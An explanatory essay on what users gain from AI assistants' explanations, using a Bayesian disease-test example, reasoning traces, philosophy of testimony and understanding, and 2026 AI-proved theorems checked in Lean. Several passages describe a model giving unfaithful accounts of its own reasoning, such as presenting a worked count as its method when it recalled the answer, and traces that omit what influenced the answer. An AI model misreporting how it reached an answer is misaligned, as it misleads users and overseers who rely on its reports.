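# What people can get from AI explanations besides correct answers

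## What an assistant gives besides the answer

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, which has learned from a vast body of text to produce new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assistants usually add reasons and worked steps to their answers, sometimes with links to web pages, and a user who is still unsure can ask why. This extra text may give the user much more than the answer, or it may only make them feel confident in the answer.

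### A positive test

A standard problem from medicine makes a good running example. Suppose 1% of people have a certain disease. A test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

Doctors often badly misjudge the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) reported asking 160 gynaecologists, at the start of a training session, how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. The right answer is about 9%, but 60% of them said 80% to 90%, and another 19% said 1%.

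Among 1,000 people, ten (1%) would have the disease, and the test would detect nine of them. It would also wrongly flag about 89 (9%) of the 990 healthy people.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

So 98 people get a positive result, and nine of them are ill. Nine out of 98 is 9.2%.

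Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

The top of the fraction is the share of all people who are ill and test positive. The bottom is the share of all people who test positive, ill or not. The formula and the table therefore contain the same reasoning, but people tend to solve such problems more often when they are stated in counts, as in the table. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, 2023) gave 577 medical students two puzzles of this type before any training. 68% of the students solved the puzzle stated in counts, and 36% solved the one stated in percentages. The puzzles also had different stories and numbers, so the format may not account for the whole gap, though earlier studies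 also found that counts help. According to Gigerenzer, counts help because a figure like "90% of cases" leaves out how many cases there are, and the reader has to multiply that back in. The table's count of nine people already reflects that number.

An assistant asked about the test could reply "about 9%" and explain it with either the formula or the count. Both explanations would be correct, but many readers would find only the count very helpful.

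### What can accompany the answer

Current models usually generate intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they reply. For the disease test, it might contain a few multiplications, a false start and a second attempt.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe what the trace does for the model. Producing one token takes one pass through the model, and each pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Nothing carries over from one pass to the next except the text so far. If S₀ is the user's question, Sₖ the text after k steps and M the model, then

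Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means that the new token goes on the end. A calculation too long for a single pass can thus run over many, with intermediate results parked in the text. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with time to add just one word before each loss. A person in that position would write notes for their own use. They might do several sums in their head and put down only the result, or use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. A trace is working material of this sort, and it need not make a good explanation for anyone else.

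Few users see a model's raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, developer documentation covering models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns it. OpenAI also withholds the trace on the models it hosts, including GPT-6.2 Astra. This is partly a change of policy, since Anthropic showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thought process in early 2025. The main exception now is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's own open-weight models, asks the services that host them to return the full trace unless a request excludes it.

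Users of the hosted models can get a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewriting of the trace. At Anthropic, a different model from the one that answered writes the summary, and the answering model never receives it. Anthropic's recent models return a summary only if an app's developer asks for one. OpenAI has the same rule, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes it for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. The developer therefore decides whether an app's users see a summary or nothing. In its Claude app, Anthropic put the summary in an expandable panel above the reply, at least for the Claude 4 models.

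Summaries differ a lot in what a reader can do with them. The sample in Anthropic's documentation, about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, lists three divisions that anyone can redo by hand. OpenAI's sample, about the capital of France, gives the reader nothing to check with. It describes Paris as a well-known fact and then considers whether the reply should have a hint of the city's charm.

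Most of the explanation that people read is in the reply itself, and much of it is post-hoc, meaning that the model writes it after the answer is fixed. If a trace has already arrived at 9%, the paragraph about 1,000 people that follows cannot change the result. When a model has no separate trace, a user can tell it to set out its steps before answering, and the steps in the response then serve as the trace. Google's *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning* recommends this because working through the steps can sometimes improve accuracy.

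A user may also ask later, "why 9%?" The model then generates a new text from whatever the conversation contains at that point, which varies by product. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped the trace from earlier turns by default, so they had only the visible conversation to work from. GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's current models keep earlier traces available by default, but the user still receives a new text and cannot simply ask for the old one. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, warns that telling the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal. It also warns that after long stretches of work the model's messages can be hard to follow, partly because they refer to thinking the user never saw.

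An assistant with a search tool can also cite sources. It sends out a query, adds the text of the retrieved pages to the model's input, and puts links next to the claims in its reply. Users of ordinary chat apps can see and follow these links. In the disease example, a link could support the three starting figures (1%, 90% and 9%), which arithmetic can't establish. It would give less support to the step from those figures to the answer, unless the page worked through that step.

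An assistant also offers dialogue. The user can ask a follow-up question, such as "why isn't it 90%, if the test catches 90% of cases?", and the model replies based on the whole conversation. The reply is also generated text, produced without special access to how the first answer came about, but the user chooses the question and can ask about the exact point where they got lost.

### Explaining the disease test and explaining the model

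An AI's explanation can be about the subject or about the model. "Of 98 people who test positive, only nine are ill" explains the subject, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how the model produced it. "The answer came from applying Bayes's rule to your figures" explains how the model reached its answer, so it is right only if the model applied the rule.

An explanation can be right about the subject but wrong about how the model reached its answer, or the reverse. The problem above is common in textbooks, and a model might produce "about 9%" because these exact numbers appeared many times in its training text. If it then presented the count of 1,000 people as its method, the user would learn how to solve the problem but be misled about how the model got its answer. Conversely, a model might answer 90% and truthfully report that it had just repeated the test's detection rate. That would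 accurately explain the model's answer but wouldn't help the user understand the disease test.

Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which stated reasons are the factors that produced the model's answer. Levy and colleagues argue that a trace is not necessarily a faithful explanation just because it helps produce the answer. They use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to get to 42. But those five numbers don't explain how the program got 42, because they leave out the rule. A program could even store every number with 10 added and subtract the 10 before each calculation. It would work just as well, but a reader who took its notes at face value would get every number wrong. Whether language models do anything like this has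 to be tested, and experiments have found traces that leave out things that influenced the answer. That may not matter to a reader who only wants to know about the disease test, because the count is valid even if the model reached 9% some other way.

### Four things a user might gain

The least a user can gain from an explanation is a reason to accept the answer. A patient reads "about 9%", sees a tidy paragraph that mentions Bayes's rule, and believes the answer. This may be sensible if the assistant is usually right about such questions. But the patient is then relying on the assistant's record rather than on what the paragraph says, and an equally tidy paragraph supporting 90% would have had the same effect.

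An explanation can also give the user a way to check the answer. The patient can use the count to confirm that 9% of 990 is about 89 and that nine out of 98 is a little over 9%. If the assistant had answered 90%, the patient could have used the same count to find the mistake. But they would need a source or a doctor to check whether 1% is the right starting figure for someone of their age and with their symptoms.

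Understanding the subject is a larger gain. People who understand why an answer is right can explain it in their own words and handle new cases. In this example, healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to one, so even a modest error rate among the healthy produces far more false positives than there are true ones. Someone who sees this can work out what happens if the disease is more common. If 10% of people have it, then of 1,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive, as do 81 of the 900 healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is now 90 out of 171, or about 53%. A person could check the original division on a calculator and still not know whether the new answer would be higher or lower.

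Feufel and colleagues came close to measuring this. They gave their medical students an hour's training in turning percentages into counts, using medical tests as examples, and then set the puzzle about poisonous mushrooms again. The share of correct answers rose from 36% to 64%. The students had applied the method to a different subject, which is one sign of understanding, but they had seen the puzzle before the training and took the second test right after it.

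Finally, an explanation might help a user predict how the model will answer other questions. For example, would the assistant say 53% if it were told that 10% of people have the disease, or would it repeat the familiar 9%? This matters little to a patient with one test result, but a great deal to a clinic that plans to ask the assistant hundreds of such questions and wants to know where it will make mistakes. A correct explanation of the disease test doesn't help the clinic if the model got its answer some other way, so the clinic needs a true explanation of how the model gets its answers.

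### How models come to write explanations

A language model learns to explain things during training, which has roughly three parts. First, developers train the model to predict the next token in text that people wrote. Textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers are full of explanations, so the model learns what usually follows a question like the one about the test. Second, people compare replies, and developers adjust the model towards the ones these raters prefer. Raters judge a reply while reading it, and may well reward an explanation for feeling clear. Third, the model answers questions whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct final answer. Levy and colleagues point out that when training rewards only the final answer, nothing constrains the trace as long as it serves that answer. A trace that reached 9.2% by steps no human could follow would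 receive the same reward as a clear count of 1,000 people. Training can still produce good explanations, because some of the human text is excellent teaching and raters often like clarity. But none of the three parts targets a reader's understanding or tests whether someone who has read the explanation could work out the 10% case alone.

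## Understanding compared with taking someone's word

Working out the 10% case without help is one of several abilities that philosophers use to define understanding. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, approached the subject through testimony, which in philosophy means another person's word taken as grounds for belief. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she argued that testimony can justify a belief but is usually a poor way to learn why the belief is true. To understand why, a person must know the reason and be able to use it in their own reasoning.

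Hills's later paper *Understanding Why* (2016) breaks this down into six abilities, which Boyd (2017) quotes in *Testifying Understanding*. The disease test can illustrate all six.

| Ability | Example from the disease test |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Read the count of 1,000 people and see why each step follows |
| Explain in one's own words | Tell a friend why most positive results are false alarms |
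| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Start from the rarity of the disease and the 9% false alarm rate, and conclude that most people who test positive are healthy |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Work out that if only one person in 1,000 has the disease, the chance falls to about 1% |
| Supply the reason for the conclusion | Start from the surprising 9%, and point out that healthy people far outnumber ill ones |
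| Supply a similar reason for a similar conclusion | Hear that nearly all the bags an airport scanner flags are harmless, and suggest that very few bags contain weapons |

Someone can have some of these abilities and lack others. A reader may follow the count line by line and still get stuck when the figures change. Boyd also quotes definitions from other philosophers that overlap with this one. Stephen Grimm defines grasping a system as being able to anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest. Kareem Khalifa defines it as reliably picking the true explanation from several possible ones. A teacher could test for any of these abilities, at least roughly, by setting a new problem.

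Knowing that something is true takes much less than understanding it. A patient who reads "about 9%" in a reliable source, and believes it, knows the chance of being ill without knowing where the figure comes from. People can even know why something is true without understanding it. In a case of Duncan Pritchard's that Boyd quotes, a house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and the owner tells his young son this when the boy asks why. The boy can repeat the right answer, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He couldn't say, for instance, whether a cabin with no electricity would be safer. A patient who has read that the chance is low "because of the base rate" may understand no more than the boy does. The base rate is the share of people who have the disease before anyone takes a test, but the phrase is little help to someone who can't connect it with the number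 of false alarms.

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to be strictly true to give understanding. Physicists often explain how gases behave with a model in which molecules have no size and don't attract each other. No such gas exists, yet the model shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti (2019) recounts that Catherine Elgin takes this as evidence that understanding doesn't require true beliefs throughout. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) report other philosophers' reply that the false parts aren't what helps. The count of 1,000 people also contains a small fiction, since a real group of that size would rarely include exactly ten ill people, nine of whom test positive. This doesn't hurt readers' understanding, because the proportions are right.

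### Why an explanation might not be enough

Teachers work largely with words, so it would be strange if words could never pass on understanding. Yet Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, describes a widespread intuition that testimony alone can't do it, because understanding means seeing something for oneself. The ability account turns this intuition into an argument:

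1. Understanding why something is so requires abilities, such as the six above.
2. Nobody acquires an ability just by hearing a statement and believing it.
3. So nobody acquires understanding just by hearing an explanation and believing it. An explanation can at most give the hearer material from which to build understanding.

Malfatti illustrates the second premise with penalty kicks. A player on the bench can take in everything a coach says about scoring a penalty, and trust the coach completely, but will still have to kick the ball to learn how to do it. The argument would also explain a difference Malfatti points out between knowledge and understanding. If a history teacher knows a date and tells it to a pupil who has good reason to trust the teacher, the pupil normally comes to know it too. But someone can believe every word of an expert's careful explanation and still not understand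 the subject.

Some philosophers would reject the first premise because they hold that understanding something is just knowing more about it, such as its causes or how it relates to other facts. On this view, the boy whose house burned down only lacks information. He could learn from testimony that damaged wires get hot, that heat can set wood alight, and that the wires ran next to a wooden beam. This reply has some force, since explanations often fail simply because they skip a step. But a student can memorise every step of a proof and still be unable to use it. Baggio (2025), in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, raises a similar problem about computers. If knowing an explanation were sufficient, a reliable program that produced barely intelligible explanations would give understanding to anyone who believed its output. That standard for understanding is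 too low. Understanding may well consist of knowledge, but the person has to be able to use that knowledge, and the first premise requires only this.

The second premise is harder to defend. Boyd's main example is from baseball. A pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which lets the batter walk to first base. A spectator who knows only a little about the game asks why, and is told that this batter is extremely good, the next one is poor, and the fielding side needs only one more out. For many listeners, that explanation will be enough for them to understand the decision. In an even easier case, almost anyone who hears that a friend left home early to avoid roadworks understands why, and could apply the same reasoning to a train strike.

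What counts as easy also depends on the listener. In another of Boyd's examples, an experienced boxer who has only fought right-handers is told that beating a left-hander is the same except that the dangerous punch comes from the other side. The boxer may now understand how to do it, while a beginner who heard the same sentence would need weeks in the gym. According to Boyd, the boxer already has connected knowledge and skill, and the new fact fits into it as the boxer takes in the sentence. So people can sometimes gain a specific ability from a statement if they already have the general one.

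A defender of the argument could answer that the boxer's understanding came mainly from years of training and that the sentence only supplied information. Boyd points out that knowledge from testimony also depends on the hearer, who has to know what the words mean and trust the speaker, or at least have no reason for doubt. Few people conclude that testimony therefore can't pass on knowledge. If understanding a statement in an easy case takes the hearer no more work than believing it, it seems arbitrary to say that testimony gives the belief directly and the understanding only indirectly.

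Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, denies that testimony reveals any general difference between knowledge and understanding. Grimm argues that both are sometimes easy to pass on and sometimes hard. The contrast looks sharp partly because, as Grimm notes, people usually illustrate easily shared knowledge with things like the weather or someone's middle name. It would be much harder to get a ten-year-old to know that 9% is a conditional probability, because the child would first have to learn what that means.

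These replies refute the claim that testimony can never give understanding, but they don't resolve the hard cases. Boyd accepts that nobody can learn an entire subject like quantum mechanics from a single exchange. A statistician who misread the disease problem might need only the reminder "1% of people have it" to see the whole answer. Someone who has never thought about false alarms would need much more explanation and probably have to try a few examples. The same explanation can therefore give one reader understanding while another just takes it on trust.

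*Moral testimony* (Hills, 2019) distinguishes transmission from propagation. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony, and it gives the learner second-hand knowledge. Propagation is teaching that gives the learner first-hand knowledge. An assistant's paragraph about 1,000 people could do either. A patient who accepts the count because the assistant wrote it has second-hand knowledge of why the answer is 9%, while one who works through the count and sees that the answer must be 9% has first-hand knowledge. Patients may not be able to tell which they have, since people often think they understand things better than they do.

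### Whether the source has to understand

It is unclear whether a language model understands anything it writes. That would matter a great deal if understanding could only come from someone who already had it. Baggio examines a family of principles that imply this. They have the awkward name "counter-closure". Closure principles carry knowledge forward, from what a person knows to what that person correctly deduces from it. Counter-closure principles go backward, from the conclusion to the premise or from the hearer to the speaker. Two of them concern testimony:

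- If a hearer knows something solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, then the speaker knows it.
- If a hearer comes to understand a phenomenon solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, then the speaker understands it.

Principles on which a speaker must know something to pass on knowledge of it are appealing because it is hard to see how anyone could hand over something they don't have. Baggio thinks these principles are false, and starts with the parallel principle about inference, that anyone who knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must know the premise. Suppose someone with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at a good watch, reads 2:58 and concludes that they aren't late. The time is actually 2:57. Nobody can know a false premise, but this person surely does know that they aren't late. Had they discovered the error, they could have fallen back on "it's about 2:58"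 and reached the same conclusion. Now suppose a classmate falsely claims to own a Ford, and someone infers that one of their classmates owns a Ford. If this is true only because a different classmate has one, the person has no other premise to fall back on and has only made a lucky guess. A false premise therefore prevents someone from knowing the conclusion in some cases but not in others, so the principle about inference is false.

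In the best-known counterexample about testimony, Jennifer Lackey imagines a creationist teacher, Stella, who teaches evolution accurately without believing it. Stella's pupils seem to learn that humans and apes have a common ancestor, even though she doesn't know this herself, because knowing something involves believing it.

Malfatti adapts the case to understanding. Lilith, a science teacher, privately denies that humans are warming the climate, but she reads the standard reports carefully and teaches what is in them. She can draw predictions from the theory and answer her pupils' questions about why the sea is rising, so she understands the theory. But she doesn't understand climate change itself, because she rejects the best explanation of it. In class she asserts that human activity is raising the temperature, without adding "according to the theory". Her pupils assume, as listeners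 generally do, that she believes it, and they come to believe it too. They now have Lilith's grasp of the theory plus the belief she lacks, so they understand climate change even though she doesn't.

This is a good but limited counterexample to the principle about understanding. Lilith lacks only one ingredient of understanding, and Malfatti requires that the speaker properly understand the theory. It doesn't follow that a source with no understanding at all could do the same.

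Baggio's own example is meant to show that people can learn from an AI system that has no beliefs. A man called Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no doctor can find the cause. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into a program called HealthBot-X, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors review the output, come to believe the diagnosis and confirm it. Baggio argues that HealthBot-X plays the same role as Stella and Lilith, because it draws competently on reliable material and the people who trust it learn something.

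The example shows the doctors gaining knowledge more clearly than it shows them gaining understanding. They clearly learn what is wrong with Tom, but whether they understand why he has these symptoms depends on what they know about the disease. The test then gives them evidence of their own. Baggio replies that understanding comes in degrees and that the doctors got a basic level of it from the program before the test. That may be right, but they would have got it the way Boyd's boxer does, by fitting a new fact into what they already knew. Tom's partner saw the same output and may have learned only the name of a disease.

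Defenders of counter-closure can adopt a weaker version, which requires only that someone at the start of the chain have the knowledge. Stella's pupils would then be learning from the biologists behind her textbooks, and an assistant's users from the people who wrote its training text. Baggio replies that some systems start new chains. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein structures that nobody had been able to work out in practice, so no earlier person had that knowledge to pass on. This is a strong objection about knowledge, but it bears less on understanding, because a predicted structure shows a protein's shape without explaining why the protein has that shape.

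A separate objection is that machines don't give testimony at all. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something is an action, and that only a moral agent can take part in giving and evaluating reasons. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, nobody can hold it to account for the worth of its claims. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) takes the middle position that a language model can sometimes be a credible expert but not a credible testifier in the standard sense. Baggio would widen the concept of testimony instead. Doctors can judge whether a heart pumps blood reliably, as hearts should, even though a heart isn't responsible for anything. Similarly, people can judge whether a program gives accurate information under normal conditions. This makes AI output open to assessment, but it doesn't make anyone answerable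 for mistakes. That lack of accountability matters more to a user who accepts "9%" on trust than to one who has worked through the count.

It also isn't settled whether AI systems lack understanding. Chen and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of account of understanding, without choosing between them. On ability-based accounts, understanding depends on what a system can do, so a system that passed tests of Hills's six abilities would have a good claim to it. On model-based accounts, it depends on what is inside the system, such as a representation of how the parts of a problem depend on each other, and good answers are only indirect evidence of that.

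This disagreement matters less to users than it might seem, because on either view the counter-closure principle for understanding can't show that they are unable to gain understanding from an assistant that has none. If the original argument about testimony is right, hearers always have to build understanding for themselves. Nobody then gains understanding solely from testimony, so the principle never applies to anyone. A source only has to supply good material, which a textbook does without understanding anything. If Boyd is right, testimony sometimes gives understanding directly, so the principle does apply, but Lilith is a counterexample to it. An assistant's lack of understanding could still do harm by making its explanations wrong more often.

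Some kinds of luck that would rule out knowledge may not rule out understanding. Boyd reports that Pritchard and Grimm both think people can understand something they could easily have got wrong, as when someone happens to open the one accurate book on a shelf of bad ones. If so, a patient can understand a result by working through a correct count, even if an unreliable assistant happened to produce it. A patient who just accepts "9%" from the same assistant has a true belief but was lucky to get it.

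### An oracle that never explains

Suppose an oracle answers every question correctly but never gives a reason. A patient who knows it is always right and asks about the disease test will learn that the chance is about 9%. This is excellent testimony because it can't be wrong, but the patient gains none of the six abilities. If the disease becomes more common, the patient has to ask again.

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. The first looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right on 83% of test questions. The second uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and is right on only 76% because it ignores air resistance. Someone who judges by scores will say the first program understands falling objects better, but someone who looks at how the programs work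 will prefer the second, because the formula captures how distance depends on time. Relying on the oracle would be like using the first program with a complete and perfect table. A person with the formula would make some mistakes, but could see that doubling the time quadruples the distance, and could keep making predictions if the oracle disappeared. Some mathematicians have similarly complained about correct proofs that nobody can explain.

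Correct answers can also mislead people who don't know what to ask. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, a forum post about AI oracles, an oracle correctly reports that a strategy will reduce the incidence of cancer, but omits that this is because everyone will be dead. A milder version could easily happen with the disease test. A patient with obvious symptoms asks about a population in which 1% of people are ill, and gets the right answer for that population, 9%. But the patient's own chance of being ill was well above 1% before the test, so 9% is much too low. Someone who understood the role of the base rate would have seen that the question was about the wrong population.

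The patient could still learn more by asking repeated questions. If the disease affects 0.1% of people, the oracle puts the chance at about 1%. If it affects 1%, 10% or 50%, the answers are about 9%, 53% and 91%. An attentive person would notice that the chance rises steeply as the disease becomes more common, and might work out why. Scientists learn in much the same way from experiments, which also come without explanations. So a source that gives no explanations can still help someone to understand, though that person has to do nearly all the reasoning. An oracle whose explanations nobody could follow would be little better than one that explained nothing.

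### When it is reasonable to accept an answer on trust

Real assistants make mistakes, so their users need grounds for trust. Boyd sets out several views of what a hearer has to do before accepting testimony. Robert Audi compares the hearer's background beliefs to a trapdoor that normally stands open and shuts only when something seems wrong. Elizabeth Fricker expects more of hearers, who should watch the speaker throughout for signs of untrustworthiness. Lackey holds that the hearer needs some positive reason to accept the report.

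The first two approaches rely on listeners noticing signs of bad testimony. Nervous or evasive people sometimes show such signs, but an assistant's wrong answer can look as tidy as a right one, so Lackey's requirement suits AI best. The best positive reason to trust an assistant is a good record on questions of the same kind, so a good record in geography is little reason to trust it on drug doses. The record should be established by people who could check the answers another way.

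How good the record has to be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the chance that a check would catch the error, and c the cost of the check. Checking is then worthwhile, roughly, when

p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of answers are wrong and a five-minute check would catch every error. If acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour, checking saves 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes. If it wastes two weeks of work, or 80 hours, checking saves about an hour and a half. People rarely know the error rate precisely, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why someone can sensibly take an assistant's word about a bus route and refuse to take it about surgery.

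A perfect oracle makes no errors, so there is no benefit in checking its answers for them. The remaining reasons for wanting more than the answer depend on the user's aims. A patient deciding whether to book a second test may need only the answer, provided they asked the right question. A medical student needs to reason about tests the oracle has no information about, on a ward where there may be no time to ask it.

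Moral questions may be a special case. *Moral Testimony* (2013), a survey by Hills, covers several explanations of why it seems odd to trust others about right and wrong, including that people ought to use their own moral understanding. But *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, argues that valuing understanding doesn't mean people should ignore good testimony. It accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, but argues that there is no reason to think people would understand more by disregarding a reliable source. The same seems true of the disease test. A student who accepts 9% on good authority can still try to work out why, and already knows that an answer of 90% means there is a mistake.

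## Proofs known to be correct but not understood

In 2026 mathematicians came close to having a source of correct answers that never explained them. AI systems proved theorems that people had attempted for decades, and a separate program confirmed many of the proofs step by step. Nobody needs an explanation to accept a theorem confirmed this way, but thousands of mathematicians said publicly that they wanted more from a proof than correctness.

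### What a proof checker certifies

The program that confirms the steps is a proof checker, and Lean is the most popular one. Proof checkers work on proofs in a formal language, where every definition and inference is explicit, so they can check a proof from the axioms to the conclusion without any understanding of the subject. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe ordinary proofs as often incomplete, with tacit assumptions, gaps and quite a few small mistakes. Readers fill the gaps from what they already know.

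A small theorem illustrates how much this leaves out. If you add up the odd numbers from 1, the totals are always squares: 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Lean would accept a formal version of this proof:

1. The first odd number is 1, which is 1².
2. Suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². So the first n + 1 odd numbers add up to (n + 1)².
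3. The claim holds for 1, so it holds for 2, so it holds for 3, and so on without end.

Many people can check a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² and still wonder why it's true. A drawing helps explain it. Three dots placed in an L around a single dot make a square of four, and five more in a larger L make a square of nine. Each L has the next odd number of dots and turns one square into the next. The drawing also suggests a similar theorem about cubes. Adding a layer to three adjoining faces of a cube of side n takes 3n² + 3n + 1 small cubes. So 1, 7, 19 and 37 should add up to a cube, and their sum is 64, or 4³.

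Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof can conclude that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the border is the important idea or that the same idea works for cubes.

Formal proofs can also hide the main idea among steps no person would bother to write down. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a theorem about algorithms that use random numbers. On paper, the proof consists of one formula and a probability argument, and Claude could put the probability argument into Lean without much trouble. The laborious part is proving that a computer can evaluate the formula in a reasonable time. That fact is so obvious that Fortnow didn't mention it when he presented the proof in 2025. The length of a passage in a Lean proof is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

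A certificate from Lean covers only the formal version of a theorem, which somebody has to write. Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that a mistake in writing it would leave Lean verifying a different theorem from the intended one. Lean's natural numbers, for instance, don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and a careless formula can look right but mean something else. Anyone who relies on the certificate has to trust or understand the formal statement, even if they never look at the proof. Lean has also had bugs, some of which allowed proofs of 0 = 1. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none so far that had one.

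People can check a proof without understanding it, too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls starting graduate school in 1985 and spending many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser Michael Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details, but Fortnow had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

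### The proofs of 2026

In May an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize (Gasarch, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more solutions at once. Aaronson counts 372 results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), while Fortnow counts 712 papers.

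On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than 600 days.

The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. One of them established the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to find an answer even slightly better than a standard approximation method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She complained that it used earlier work without discussing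 why this was possible despite known impossibility results. The Lean certificate guarantees that the proof gets past those obstacles, but experts also want to know how, because the same method may get past others.

In November, Aaronson (2026) raised a similar question in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* about two new proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI. The proofs establish that a quantity called the permanent can't be computed by a short sequence of additions and multiplications. Aaronson could see how the arguments might avoid one famous barrier to such proofs, but couldn't yet explain how they avoid another.

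### The dispute over understanding

Three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. They include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Terence Tao, who posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao signed even though he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

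The signatories argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the ideas, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks, so they have reason to announce a solution quickly and move on to the next one. The signatories fear that this will leave mathematics with more and more true statements and too few people working to understand them. They also worry about students, who often work on problems mainly to develop their skills.

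These concerns are older than current AI. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston published an essay on proof and progress, which Ng (2026) quotes at length in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*. Thurston rephrased the question of what mathematicians accomplish as how they advance human understanding of mathematics. His main example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a massive computer calculation, which left many mathematicians unhappy. Thurston thought these mathematicians had little doubt that the theorem was true but wanted a proof that people could understand. He saw something similar on a smaller scale when people new to computers print out the first 10,000 primes and find that they didn't really want the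 list. He thought the proofs that people can understand and check for themselves mattered most, though he wasn't against formal proofs and expected software for writing them to become a standard tool.

De Toffoli and Duede go further and make understanding part of the concept of proof. On their view, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can pass its ideas to each other. Each of them can then, in principle, check the proof without trusting anyone, which gives them a reason to believe the theorem that isn't testimony. A human reader can't check a proof of 17.4 million lines this way. Anyone with a suitable computer can run Lean on it, so they don't have to take Alpöge's word for the result, but they still have to rely on Lean. Lean's check gives them a good reason to believe the result, like the reason people have for trusting an accurate watch, but it doesn't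 give them the ideas in the proof.

Mathematicians already rely on each other in much the same way. In his reply to the declaration, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Google DeepMind mathematician Timothy Nguyen points out that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field, even after hearing their authors lecture on them.

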